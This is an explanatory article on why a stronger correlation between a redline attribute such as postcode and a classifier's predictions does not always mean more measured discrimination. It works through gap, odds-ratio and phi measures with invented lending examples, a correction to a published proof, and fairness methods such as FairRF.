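# Why a stronger correlation between a redline attribute and a classifier's predictions does not reliably mean more discrimination

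## Redline attributes and the measurement of discrimination

A redline attribute is information about a person that the law does not protect but that is correlated with something the law does protect. The standard example is an address. Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans to decide who should get credit. The law forbids it to treat applicants differently by race, so the lender deletes the race column but keeps the postcode, which helps predict who repays. If people of one race live mostly in a few districts, the model can still turn them down more often than everyone else because of where they live.

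Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) argued in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* that the relation between correlation and discrimination is not monotone, so a stronger correlation can go together with less discrimination. With postcode as the redline attribute, for example, the difference between racial groups in a model's decisions would seem to grow as postcode tracks race more closely, or as the decisions track postcode more closely. Whether the 2018 argument is right depends a good deal on which correlation one means and how one measures discrimination.

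### Redlining on maps and in data

The term "redline" comes from American mortgage lending. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk and coloured the worst grade red on its maps. Black neighbourhoods overwhelmingly got that grade. *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of work by Price Fishback and three other economists, reports that the maps locked in existing segregation rather than creating it. Similarly, a credit model trained today does not create the residential patterns that make an address informative about race.

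Data miners adopted the term "redlining" around 2010. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) credits the phrase "red-lining effect" to a 2010 paper by Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, while *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) traces it to Kamiran and Calders's own 2009 paper. In both accounts, the phrase means that deleting the protected attribute does not always remove the discrimination, because other attributes correlate with the deleted one. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) uses "redlining" more loosely, as another name for indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

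The other attributes need not include an address, and none of them has to predict the sensitive attribute by itself. *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2015) describes an employer that never asks about race or gender but could predict both fairly precisely from other answers on the application form, such as place of residence and work experience.

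Kamishima and colleagues describe a result from Calders and Verwer, who used US census records to predict whether a person had a high income. In the records, about 30% of men and 11% of women did, a difference of 19 percentage points. Calders and Verwer trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. The difference in its predictions was about 34 points with sex as an input and 28 points without it, so removing sex narrowed the difference by about 6 points but still left it wider than in the records. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening mainly to classifiers' tendency to discard rare patterns when they generalise, such as high-income women in this data.

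Kamiran and Calders ran the same comparison with a decision tree on four datasets. These are the differences they found in the tree's predictions, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Protected attribute kept | Protected attribute deleted |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| US census income | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Communities and crimes | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.9 | 17.9 |

Kamiran and Calders read this as clear confirmation of the red-lining effect, and they are right in that a sizeable difference remains in every row. But the size of the effect varies a lot from one dataset to the next. The deletion achieved nothing on the US census data. On the Dutch data, where the task was to predict who held a prestigious occupation, it removed nearly half of the difference between men and women. The changes in the German and the communities data are small enough, on one or two thousand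 records each, that they may be noise. Knowing that redline attributes are present is therefore not enough to predict how much discrimination will remain.

### Four yes/no variables

Four variables are enough to state the problem, and it is simplest to let each take only the values 1 and 0.

- **P** is the protected attribute, such as race or sex. P=1 marks the group that the law protects.
- **A** is the redline attribute. For the lender, A=1 could mean that the applicant lives in a particular district.
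- **D** is the outcome in the records, with 1 as the value people want: the applicant got the job, say, or repaid the loan.
- **D̂** (read "D-hat") is the model's prediction of D, again with 1 as the value people want.

D is only what somebody recorded. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment bureau that records a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. If companies systematically favoured white men for board positions, the bureau's files reflect that preference as well as whatever they show about merit, and a model that reproduces D perfectly will reproduce the preference too.

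### Measuring the difference

Kamiran and Calders illustrate their measure with ten invented job applicants, five women and five men. Sex is the protected attribute. Sorted by sex and by result, the ten fall into four cells, here with a letter for each count:

| | Women (P=1) | Men (P=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (D=1) | w = 2 | x = 4 | 6 |
| Rejected (D=0) | y = 3 | z = 1 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

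The **data gap** is the share of the protected group with the favourable result minus the share of everyone else:

data gap = w/(w + y) − x/(x + z) = 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.40

A negative gap means that the protected group does worse, and zero means that the two groups do equally well. Liu and colleagues subtract in this order. Kamiran and Calders, like Kamishima and colleagues, subtract in the opposite order, so they get a discrimination of plus 40% for the same ten applicants. Only the sign differs, but this is easy to miss when comparing papers.

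The **prediction gap** is the same calculation with D̂ in place of D. The example also records which kind of job each person applied for, and all three applicants for jobs in education were women. Suppose a classifier rejects those three and accepts everybody else. It makes no use of sex. It accepts two of the five women and all five men:

prediction gap = 2/5 − 5/5 = −0.60

This classifier agrees with the recorded decision for nine of the ten applicants. Its one mistake is to accept a man whom the employer had rejected. Because his group has only five people, this widens the gap from −0.40 to −0.60.

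The gap is a difference between two shares. Another common measure, the **odds ratio**, divides instead. The odds of acceptance are the number accepted over the number rejected, which is 2 to 3 for the women and 4 to 1 for the men. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second:

odds ratio = (w × z)/(x × y) = (2 × 1)/(4 × 3) ≈ 0.17

An odds ratio of 1 means no association between sex and acceptance. Values below 1 mean that the protected group has worse odds of acceptance, and values above 1 mean that it has better odds. The ratio has no upper limit, and a single empty cell can make it 0 or infinite. The education rule above rejects no men, so z is 0 and the odds ratio for its predictions is also 0, even though the rule accepts two women in five.

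The **phi coefficient** is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to two yes/no variables. It runs from −1 to 1:

phi = (w × z − x × y)/√[(w + x)(y + z)(w + y)(x + z)] = (2 − 12)/√(6 × 4 × 5 × 5) ≈ −0.41

All three measures agree about when there is nothing to report. If w × z equals x × y, the gap is 0, the odds ratio is 1 and phi is 0. Otherwise they are different quantities. Phi and the gap have a simple connection, in which p stands for the protected group's share of all the people and q for the share of all the people with the favourable result:

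phi = gap × √[p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))]

Among the ten applicants, p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, both near the middle, so phi and the gap are nearly equal. They are identical when exactly half the people belong to the protected group and half get the favourable result. They differ more as either share moves towards 0 or 1.

In this literature, "discrimination" usually means one of these numbers, most often the gap, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. It doesn't require intent. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, count a rule as indirectly discriminating if it imposes disproportionate burdens on a group "intentionally or not". A gap also doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. According to Žliobaitė, US courts look at a ratio and treat decisions as discriminatory when the protected group's rate of favourable results is below 80% of the other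 group's. Approval rates of 10% and 20% fail that test, and rates of 80% and 90% pass it, though the gap is −0.10 both times. The gap doesn't adjust for explanatory attributes such as profession, which many people would accept as a legitimate reason for part of a difference. With few applicants, it may be due to chance, and ten are far too few to rule that out for a gap of −0.40. Kamiran and Calders point out that a significance test can show that a difference exists but not how severe it is, so they measure severity by the difference in rates.

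### Three correlations

An argument about redline attributes can involve at least three correlations, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The correlation of A with P measures how well the postcode predicts membership of the protected group in the population, and the lender cannot change it by changing the model. The correlation of A with D̂ measures how closely the model's decisions follow the postcode. The correlation of P with D measures whether the protected group was already doing worse in the records before anyone trained a model. The quantity to be explained is the prediction gap, which relates P to D̂ and is distinct from all three. A correlation is "stronger" here if it is further from zero in either direction, so a phi of −0.8 is stronger than a phi of 0.3.

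An example from Ruggieri and colleagues shows why the link between the redline attribute A and the decisions needs separate evidence from the link between A and the protected attribute P. Suppose an analyst has credit decisions that contain no information about race, and finds that 95% of the people in one New York neighbourhood got a bad credit rating, against 25% in the whole city. This links A, the neighbourhood, to the decisions, but it does not yet show redlining because the analyst doesn't know who lives there. Census data then show that 80% of the residents are black, which links A to P. Out of every 100 residents, 80 are black and only 5 avoided the bad rating. Even if all 5 were black, 75 of the 80 black residents got the bad rating, which is about 94%, or some 3.7 times the city's rate.

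The reasoning is sound and does not require knowing any individual's race. However, it compares the black residents of one neighbourhood with the city, not black applicants with other applicants. To measure the gap between those two groups, the analyst would also have to know how both fared in the rest of the city.

A larger invented population makes it possible to follow all the quantities at once. Take 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from the protected group and 500 others, in a city with one redlined area:

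| | Protected group (P=1) | Others (P=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redlined area (A=1) | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Elsewhere (A=0) | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The phi formula works for any pair of yes/no variables, so it applies to A and P just as it did to sex and acceptance:

phi of A and P = (300 × 300 − 200 × 200)/√(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 50,000/250,000 = 0.20

This correlation is modest. Someone guessing each applicant's group from the area alone would be right for about 600 of the 1,000, compared with about 500 by tossing a coin.

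Where these people live does not determine the other two correlations. A lender that refused everyone in the redlined area and approved everyone elsewhere would have a phi of −1 between A and D̂, while a lender that chose by lottery from the same applicants would have a phi of about 0. The protected group might also have repaid less often than the others, more often, or equally often. The lender that refused everyone in the redlined area would approve 200 of the 500 protected applicants and 300 of the 500 others, a prediction gap of −0.20, even if both groups had always repaid their loans at the same rate.

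## Why stronger correlation is expected to bring more discrimination

The lender that refused everyone in the redlined area had a prediction gap of −0.20 because 60% of the protected group live there, compared with 40% of the others. The policy therefore raises the protected group's refusal rate by 20 percentage points more. If the two groups were more segregated, the same policy would produce a larger gap.

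*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates the same worry with a bank that predicts default from postcodes. Its analysis comes from a 2016 paper by Barocas and Selbst, who use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where another column in the data reveals a person's group. Because that column may also be relevant to the decision, they think that protecting the group usually means losing some accuracy.

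### The product rule

The worry has an exact form when predictions depend on group only through the redline attribute. Write s₁ for the selection rate in the redlined area (A=1) and s₀ for the selection rate elsewhere (A=0). Let a be the share of the protected group with A=1, and b the share of the others with A=1. The protected group's overall selection rate is then an average of the two areas' rates, weighted by where its members live:

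a × s₁ + (1 − a) × s₀ = s₀ + a × (s₁ − s₀)

The rate for the others is the same expression with b in place of a. Subtracting one from the other removes the lone s₀ and leaves the **product rule**:

prediction gap = (s₁ − s₀) × (a − b)

The term s₁ − s₀ measures how differently the classifier treats the two areas, and a − b measures how differently the two groups are spread across them.

Suppose **classifier X** uses only the area to decide on the same 1,000 applicants, with a = 0.60 and b = 0.40. It approves 30% of applicants in the redlined area and 70% elsewhere, chosen at random within each group.

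| | Protected group (P=1) | Others (P=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the redlined area | 90 of 300 | 60 of 200 |
| Approved elsewhere | 140 of 200 | 210 of 300 |
| Approved overall | 230 of 500 (46%) | 270 of 500 (54%) |

The gap is 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08, and the product rule gives the same answer: −0.40 × 0.20 = −0.08.

If the approval rates change to 20% and 80%, still based only on the area, the predictions follow the area more closely and the gap grows to −0.60 × 0.20 = −0.12. If the rates stay at 30% and 70% but the city is more segregated, with 80% of the protected group and 20% of the others in the redlined area, the gap is −0.40 × 0.60 = −0.24. That is three times the original gap, though the classifier has not changed.

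The rule also works with phi coefficients. When predictions depend on group only through A, the correlations multiply:

phi of P and D̂ = (phi of A and P) × (phi of A and D̂)

For classifier X this is 0.20 × −0.40 = −0.08, which equals the gap because half the applicants are in the protected group and half are approved. As long as those shares stay fixed, strengthening either correlation widens the gap, unless the other is zero. If both groups are equally likely to live in an area, treating that area harshly produces no gap. The gap can also favour the protected group, if the lender prefers the area where more of that group's members live. With these qualifications, the expectation is correct for a classifier like X.

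### The condition behind the rule

The derivation used the same s₁ and the same s₀ for both groups, which requires approval to be unrelated to group within each area. The lottery ensures this for classifier X, but leaving race out of the inputs is not enough in general, because a classifier with further inputs, such as income, may approve protected applicants more or less often than other applicants in the same area.

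Part of the reasoning still holds if all the inputs are treated together as one large attribute. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018) do this in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, with a chain from group to inputs to prediction. A model that does not use the protected attribute predicts from the inputs alone, so each group's rate of favourable predictions depends only on that group's mix of inputs. The two rates can differ only if the two mixes differ. This holds for any number of inputs, but it is weaker than the product rule, because the mixes can differ without any gap between the rates, and it does not show what happens when one particular input becomes more closely correlated with the group.

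Wang and colleagues also give an example that the simple explanation seems to fit. They used records of 5,278 people from a Florida county, 3,175 of them African American and 2,103 white, to train a model to predict arrest within two years of release, without race as an input. The average prediction was still 0.543 for African Americans and 0.438 for white people. They found evidence that the number of prior offences contributed to this difference, but little evidence that length of stay in custody did. In these data, prior offences correlate strongly with later arrest and are more numerous on average among African Americans, so both factors in the product are large.

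### What biased records add

The product rule takes the selection rates as given, so the case for expecting more discrimination must also explain why a trained model would treat the areas differently. One reason is past discrimination.

Suppose loan officers used to approve 40% of protected applicants and 80% of the others, wherever they lived, so the data gap is −0.40. In the redlined area, they approved 120 of 300 protected applicants and 160 of 200 others, or 56% overall. Elsewhere, they approved 80 of 200 protected applicants and 240 of 300 others, or 64% overall. The officers ignored the area, but it still helps predict their decisions because a larger share of applicants there are protected.

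A model that sees only the area, and approves the recorded share of applicants in each, will have a prediction gap of (0.56 − 0.64) × 0.20 = −0.016. That is small. In the more segregated city, however, the same officers would have approved 48% in the redlined area and 72% elsewhere, and the model's gap would be (0.48 − 0.72) × 0.60 = −0.144. The correlation between area and group tripled, from 0.20 to 0.60, and the gap grew ninefold. For a model of this kind, and for officers who ignored the area, the general formula is:

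prediction gap = data gap × (phi of A and P)²

The correlation between area and group has two effects. It makes the officers' bias show up in the figures for each area, and it then turns the model's different treatment of areas into different treatment of groups. If the correlation were 1, the area would identify the group exactly, and the model would reproduce the whole gap of −0.40 in the data.

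Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They do not deny that redline attributes often transmit discrimination, only that a stronger correlation always means more of it. If the training data are discriminatory, they write, using redline attributes has "a high chance" of improving the predictions and of making the model discriminatory. If both groups have the same share of favourable outcomes in the data, they expect a redline attribute to predict poorly, so a model is less likely to use it. They also say that any highly accurate model will discriminate heavily when the protected attribute and the outcome are highly correlated, though they add that a model's errors can weaken the effect. They make these points in passing and do not support them with measurements.

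### Removing the correlated inputs

The most direct way to act on this expectation is to delete the protected attribute and whatever correlates most with it. Kamiran and Calders call this "suppression" and use it as the baseline for judging their own methods. They report that on the US census income data, each further deletion typically lowered both discrimination and accuracy. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes deleting only the protected attribute as a naive approach used in practice, and presents deleting its closest correlates as the next step. *A Conceptual Model for Context Awareness in Ethical Data Management* (2025) still calls the two deletions together "a typical baseline solution". *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, more cautiously recommends testing and documenting every input that has a medium to high correlation with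 the protected attribute.

Other tools also keep the inputs but remove their correlation with the protected attribute. *Preprocessing*, part of the user guide for the Python fairness toolkit Fairlearn, describes one called CorrelationRemover. It fits a linear regression that predicts each input from the protected attribute, then subtracts the part of the input that the regression explains. A setting called alpha controls how much of the correlation it removes.

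For the 1,000 applicants, full removal means subtracting 0.1 from the area value of protected applicants and adding 0.1 for everyone else. A protected applicant in the redlined area goes from 1 to 0.9, and a neighbour from the other group goes from 1 to 1.1. Outside the area, the value goes from 0 to −0.1 for protected applicants and to 0.1 for the others. Both groups now average 0.5, so the correlation is zero, and any score that simply adds or subtracts a multiple of this value will have the same average in both groups.

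But the four new values also reveal each applicant's group. A decision tree can treat 0.9 and 1.1 as separate cases, so it could sort the two groups perfectly, which it could not do from the original column. According to Fairlearn, uncorrelated variables can still be dependent, and the tool should suit linear models best.

### Controlling predictions through related features

A lender that never recorded its applicants' race can't calculate which inputs correlate with it, and can't penalise a model directly for treating the races differently. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, propose to use redline attributes as substitutes. They assume that experts can name some "related features" that correlate highly with the missing attribute. Their method, FairRF, keeps these features as inputs but trains the classifier to make predictions that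 do not correlate with them. It minimises

prediction error + η × Σ λⱼ × |covariance of related feature j with the predictions|

where η sets the overall strength of the penalty and the weights λⱼ, which add up to 1, divide it among the features. Training adjusts the weights too, with an extra term to stop one feature from taking all of the weight. Since the method never sees the protected attribute, it can't give the most weight to the features that track it best. It favours features whose covariance with the predictions is already small, on the reasoning that a good penalty should cost little accuracy.

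The justification is a theorem about three correlations. Zhao and colleagues treat each correlation as the cosine of an angle, so that two variables with a correlation of 1 point in the same direction and two with a correlation of 0 stand at right angles. If the angle between a related feature and the protected attribute is α, and the angle between the feature and the predictions is within δ of a right angle, then the angle between the protected attribute and the predictions is within α + δ of a right angle. In the best case δ is 0, meaning that training has removed the correlation between feature and predictions completely. The correlation between the protected attribute and the predictions can then still be as large as √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the feature and the protected attribute:

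| Correlation of the feature with the protected attribute (r) | Largest correlation the predictions can still have with the protected attribute |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

Zhao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap, and the limit is close to zero only when the feature is almost a copy of the protected attribute. They do not prove that every reduction in the correlation between the feature and the predictions reduces the gap. For a feature like area in the example of 1,000 applicants, where r is 0.20, the theorem rules out almost no possible gap. The limit is so loose because it allows for predictions that depend on group in ways that don't involve the feature. The product rule's condition excludes such dependence, so when it holds, reducing the correlation between A and D̂ to zero would also reduce the gap to zero,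 however weak the feature.

The method reduced the gap in experiments that measured it using average predicted scores rather than yes/no decisions. On US census income data, with age, marital status and family relationship as the features related to gender, the gap between men and women fell from 0.089 to 0.066, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.2%. A version given gender during training reduced the gap to 0.058. On criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.171 to 0.143.

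Zhao and colleagues also replaced the experts' features with randomly chosen ones. The gap was 0.057 on the income data, slightly smaller than with the experts' features, and 0.161 on the criminal records, somewhat larger. The income data contain only about a dozen features, so some of the random sets probably included the related ones, and results vary enough between runs that neither comparison is decisive. Still, the results only weakly support the idea that FairRF works because its features correlate with the protected attribute. Penalising the model's use of almost any feature may make its predictions more uniform and shrink the gap a little.

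### Stand-ins in face recognition

In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to models that recognise features such as sideburns or grey hair in photographs of faces. They want the models to work equally well for men and women, or for young and old, without using gender or age labels in training.

Majumdar and colleagues begin with an ordinary model and check how its accuracy varies with the other labels in the dataset. They use the label with the largest variation as a stand-in for the protected attribute. If the model recognises sideburns, they divide the photographs into four classes by whether each shows sideburns and whether it shows the stand-in feature. They then train the network to keep each class tightly grouped in its internal representation and far from the other three. They can add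 a second stand-in that is statistically independent of the first, which makes it more likely to capture something new. Ideally, they write, the stand-in would be "fully correlated" with the protected attribute, because separating the classes by one would then separate them by the other.

They measured how closely the stand-ins for three models tracked gender. The table sets the correlation for the first stand-in beside the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points:

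| Feature to recognise | Correlation of stand-in with gender | Difference, ordinary model | Difference, with stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideburns | 0.79 | 11.98 | 6.16 |
| Necktie | 0.19 | 17.96 | 9.18 |
| Grey hair | 0.11 | 5.92 | 3.35 |

The method cut the difference by 49%, 49% and 43%. The stand-in for sideburns was four times as strongly correlated with gender as the one for neckties, but it did no better. Majumdar and colleagues instead cite the effect of adding the second stand-in. It helped a little for neckties, where its correlation with gender was 0.42, and did slight harm in the other two cases, where the correlation was below 0.1. That fits their explanation, but three cases are too few to establish it.

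These results are hard to apply to redlining, mainly because equal accuracy and equal selection rates are different goals. In one example from Majumdar and colleagues, the ordinary model predicted that nobody in the test photographs had a fringe, so it had no prediction gap. With two stand-ins, the model predicted a fringe for 337 of 1,460 women and 713 of 5,420 men, or 23% and 13%, close to the true shares. Majumdar and colleagues count this as a fall in bias from 10.73% to 0.08%, because their measure compares the model's errors in the two groups. But the prediction gap rose from zero to about 10 percentage points.

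## Base rates and the published argument against the expectation

Under the product rule, a stronger correlation means a wider gap only if the group sizes and the share of applicants the lender approves stay the same. Liu and colleagues' published argument against the expectation depends on letting these change, although they do not present it that way.

Liu and colleagues base their argument on two lemmas, or intermediate results. According to Lemma 2, a model that makes no errors has the same gap as its training data, while errors can make the gap larger or smaller, so they may strengthen or weaken the effect of a redline attribute. Lemma 6 concerns the correlation between the protected attribute P and the outcome D. Its first part, which is correct, is that the data gap is zero exactly when P and D are unrelated. Its second part is that "less correlation does not mean less discrimination".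 From these results, they conclude that the relationship between redline attributes and a model's discrimination "is not intuitive".

The sentence that describes the intuition contains a slip. It refers to a higher correlation between A and P and a "higher correlation between P and P", but a variable's correlation with itself is always 1. Liu and colleagues must have meant P and D, because they go on to discuss the correlation of P with D, and another version of the paper has "P and D" at this point. With this correction, the intuition involves the same two correlations as the formula for the biased loan officers.

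However, neither lemma includes the redline attribute A, and Lemma 6 does not include a model either. Lemma 6 compares the odds ratio with the gap, both calculated from the same four counts. Even if it is true, showing anything about postcodes requires a further step.

### The error in the proof

Liu and colleagues measure correlation by the odds ratio and count it as stronger the further the ratio is from 1. That distance depends on which group's odds are divided by the other's. The ten job applicants had an odds ratio of 1/6, which is 5/6 away from 1, but dividing the men's odds by the women's instead gives 6, which is 5 away. This problem doesn't arise in the proof, which covers only ratios above 1, where the protected group does better. The argument about size would be the same if that group did worse.

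To prove the second part, they need two datasets in which the less correlated one has the larger gap. They build a family of datasets from the numbers K, m and w, and offer m = 2 and w = 0.2 as an example. K only sets the scale, and K = 5 gives whole people:

| | Protected group, favourable | Others, favourable | Odds ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 | 2 | 1/6 |
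| Dataset 2 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 5 | 1/3 |

Dataset 1 has a weaker correlation and a smaller gap than dataset 2, so the example fits the ordinary expectation and does not support the published argument against it. The first gap minus the second is −1/6, not the published +1/2.

The cause is a wrong sign. In general, the odds ratios are m and 1/w, and the difference between the gaps is

[m/(m + 1) − 1/2] − [1/2 − w/(w + 1)] = m/(m + 1) + w/(w + 1) − 1

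The proof has m/(m + 1) − w/(w + 1) instead. The correct expression is positive only if m is greater than 1/w. But Dataset 1 is less correlated only if m is less than 1/w, so the two requirements contradict each other.

Trying other values of m and w won't help. In each dataset, one of the two groups splits exactly half and half, and this ties the gap to the odds ratio:

gap = ½ × (odds ratio − 1)/(odds ratio + 1)

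The fraction on the right is Yule's Q, a century-old measure of association that Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) derive from the odds ratio in this way in *Measuring Dependence between Events*. Q rises with the odds ratio, so in this family a higher odds ratio always comes with a larger gap. The version of Liu and colleagues' paper with the right letters in the garbled sentence still has the wrong sign in the proof and the same answer of 1/2.

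### A counterexample that works

The lemma is true all the same. Suppose two lenders each have 100 protected applicants and 100 others. A moderate lender approves half of all its applicants, and a strict lender approves fewer than one in ten:

| | Moderate lender | Strict lender |
|---|---|---|
| Protected applicants approved | 40 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Other applicants approved | 60 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
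| Gap | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Phi | −0.20 | −0.27 |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Inverting the odds ratios so that they are above 1, as in the proof, gives 2.25 for the moderate lender and 18.9 for the strict one. Group and approval are more strongly correlated at the strict lender by both phi and the odds ratio, even though its gap is smaller.

The reason lies in the formula that connects phi and the gap, where p is the protected group's share of applicants and q is now the overall selection rate:

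phi = gap × √[p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))]

Both lenders have p = 0.5. The moderate lender has q = 0.5, so phi equals the gap. The strict lender approves 17 of 200 applicants, so q is 0.085 and the square root is about 1.79, which turns a gap of −0.15 into a phi of −0.27. When a lender refuses nearly everyone, its decisions vary little between applicants, so a given gap accounts for a larger share of that variation.

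The effect grows quickly as approval becomes rarer. With two groups of equal size, the figures are as follows, ignoring signs:

| Selection rate | Phi divided by gap | Largest possible gap | Largest possible phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 2.29 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 5.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last two columns give the result if every approval goes to the same group. If a lender approves 1% of applicants, all from one group, phi is only 0.10, which most people would call a weak correlation. For this reason, Pohle and colleagues argue against using phi to measure how strongly two events depend on each other. They consider it a better measure of how close two events are to being identical.

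When the protected group is a small minority, the correlation can be weak despite a serious gap in approval rates. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to the protected group, and a lender approves 32 of them and 468 of the other 900. The approval rates are 32% and 52%, so the gap is −0.20, the same as at the moderate lender, but phi is only −0.12.

### When the measures have to move together

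The counterexample compares lenders with different selection rates, and it only works if the selection rate or the group sizes differ. If the group sizes and the total number of approvals are fixed, the number of protected applicants approved determines the other three counts. Moving one approval from the protected group to the other group lowers the protected group's approval rate and raises the other's, so the gap shifts against the protected group. The odds ratio also falls, because both counts in its numerator go down and both in its denominator go up. Phi changes with the gap, because the square-root factor in its formula stays the same.

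Pohle and colleagues state that if two tables have the same row and column totals, either one shows stronger dependence than the other or they are equal, and both phi and the odds ratio follow that order. Two lenders that have the same mix of applicants and approve the same share therefore can't provide a counterexample to the expectation.

Liu and colleagues come close to this point when they note that the gap and the odds ratio rise together if only the number of protected people with a favourable outcome goes up. They add that the trend fails if other counts can change. In fact, changing any single count moves the two measures in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if at least two counts change at once, as when a lender becomes much stricter with everybody.

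### From the lemma to redline attributes

The same arithmetic applies to a redline attribute, and this supplies the missing step in the published argument. Classifier X approved 30% of applicants in the redlined area and 70% elsewhere. **Classifier Y** is applied to the same 1,000 applicants but refuses everyone in the redlined area and approves 30% elsewhere, again by lottery.

| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
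|---|---|---|
| Protected applicants approved | 230 of 500 (46%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Other applicants approved | 270 of 500 (54%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| Phi of area and approval | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Gap | −0.08 | −0.06 |

Classifier Y's predictions correlate slightly more strongly with area than classifier X's, but its gap is a quarter smaller. The product rule holds for both. It multiplies differences in rates, and the difference between the two areas' approval rates is 40 points under X and 30 under Y. Approvals are rarer under Y, which keeps phi from falling as well.

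The correlation between area and group can also be misleading. It was 0.20 in the original city. Suppose instead that the redlined area contains only 50 applicants, all protected. The correlation rises to 0.23, but 90% of the protected group live elsewhere. With classifier X's approval rates, 66% of protected applicants and 70% of the others get a loan, so the gap halves to −0.04.

These examples involve no prediction errors and no inputs besides the area. They show that the expectation fails as a general rule, at least for anyone who measures correlation by phi and discrimination by the gap. They matter less in practice, because the differences in correlation are small and the selection rate or the size of the area had to change a great deal to produce them.

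### Differences and ratios

The expectation can be defended if discrimination is measured by the ratio of approval rates, because the stronger correlation then goes with more discrimination in both pairs. The strict lender approves other applicants at sixteen times the rate of protected ones, a ratio of 0.06, while the lender it is compared with approves them at one and a half times the rate, a ratio of 0.67. It seems perverse to call the strict lender less discriminatory. Classifier Y also has a ratio of 0.67, which fails the 80% test, while classifier X passes with 0.85.

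*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the ratio to the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and describes the ratio as a general convention in fairness research. The rule's legal future is uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the commission's guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

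A ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. The strict lender refuses 99 protected applicants and 84 others, so it refuses protected applicants 1.18 times as often. The moderate lender refuses 60 and 40, or 1.5 times as often, so it is again the worse one by this ratio. The gap stays the same size whichever result one counts, and only its sign changes.

Statisticians have long faced this difficulty. Pohle and colleagues reproduce figures from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, when 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The unvaccinated patients were 89% as likely to recover, which sounds like a modest disadvantage, but about 12 times as likely to die. For the same patients, phi is 0.23 and Yule's Q is 0.86.

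Ratios are also unstable when approvals are rare. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) estimates both kinds of measure from incomplete records. It notes that small shifts in the underlying rates can change the ratio a lot, and it discards scenarios where the ratio exceeds 5. If the strict lender approved one more protected applicant, its ratio would double from 0.06 to 0.13, while its gap would change by only one percentage point.

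### How the measures respond to class balance and group size

Žliobaitė tested the measures by simulation. Each run gave 10,000 people random scores and random group membership, then introduced a known amount of discrimination. For 50% discrimination, for example, the simulation picked half the people at random and reassigned their group labels so that the highest scorers in that half were in the unprotected group. The top scorers overall then got the favourable decision, with the cut-off set to produce a chosen selection rate. A good measure should match the amount of discrimination introduced, whatever the selection rate and group sizes.

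The gap measured discrimination well only when the two groups were close to equal in size and about half of all decisions were favourable. When 90% of people belonged to the protected group and 90% of all people got the favourable decision, the gap stayed near zero even with almost complete discrimination. In a group of 100 people, if all 10 unprotected people succeed, 80 favourable decisions remain for the 90 protected people, so the gap cannot exceed about 11 percentage points. At low selection rates, the ratios could indicate heavy discrimination when the simulation had introduced almost none.

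Žliobaitė advises against ratios and recommends the **normalised difference**, which divides the size of the gap by the largest gap possible with the same selection rate and group sizes. When the protected group does worse, this equals a coefficient that the ecologist Cole proposed in 1949 and that Pohle and colleagues also favour. At the moderate lender, the largest possible gap is 1, so the normalised difference is 0.20. At the strict lender, the largest possible gap is 0.17, which would occur if all 17 approvals went to the other group, so the normalised difference is 0.15/0.17, or 0.88.

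So even a measure based on differences can put the strict lender far ahead in discrimination, and the counterexample to the expectation disappears once more. But a different lender brings it back. Suppose a cautious lender approves 7 of 100 protected applicants and 13 of 100 others:

| | Moderate lender | Strict lender | Cautious lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: protected, others | 40, 60 | 1, 16 | 7, 13 |
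| Phi | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Gap | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
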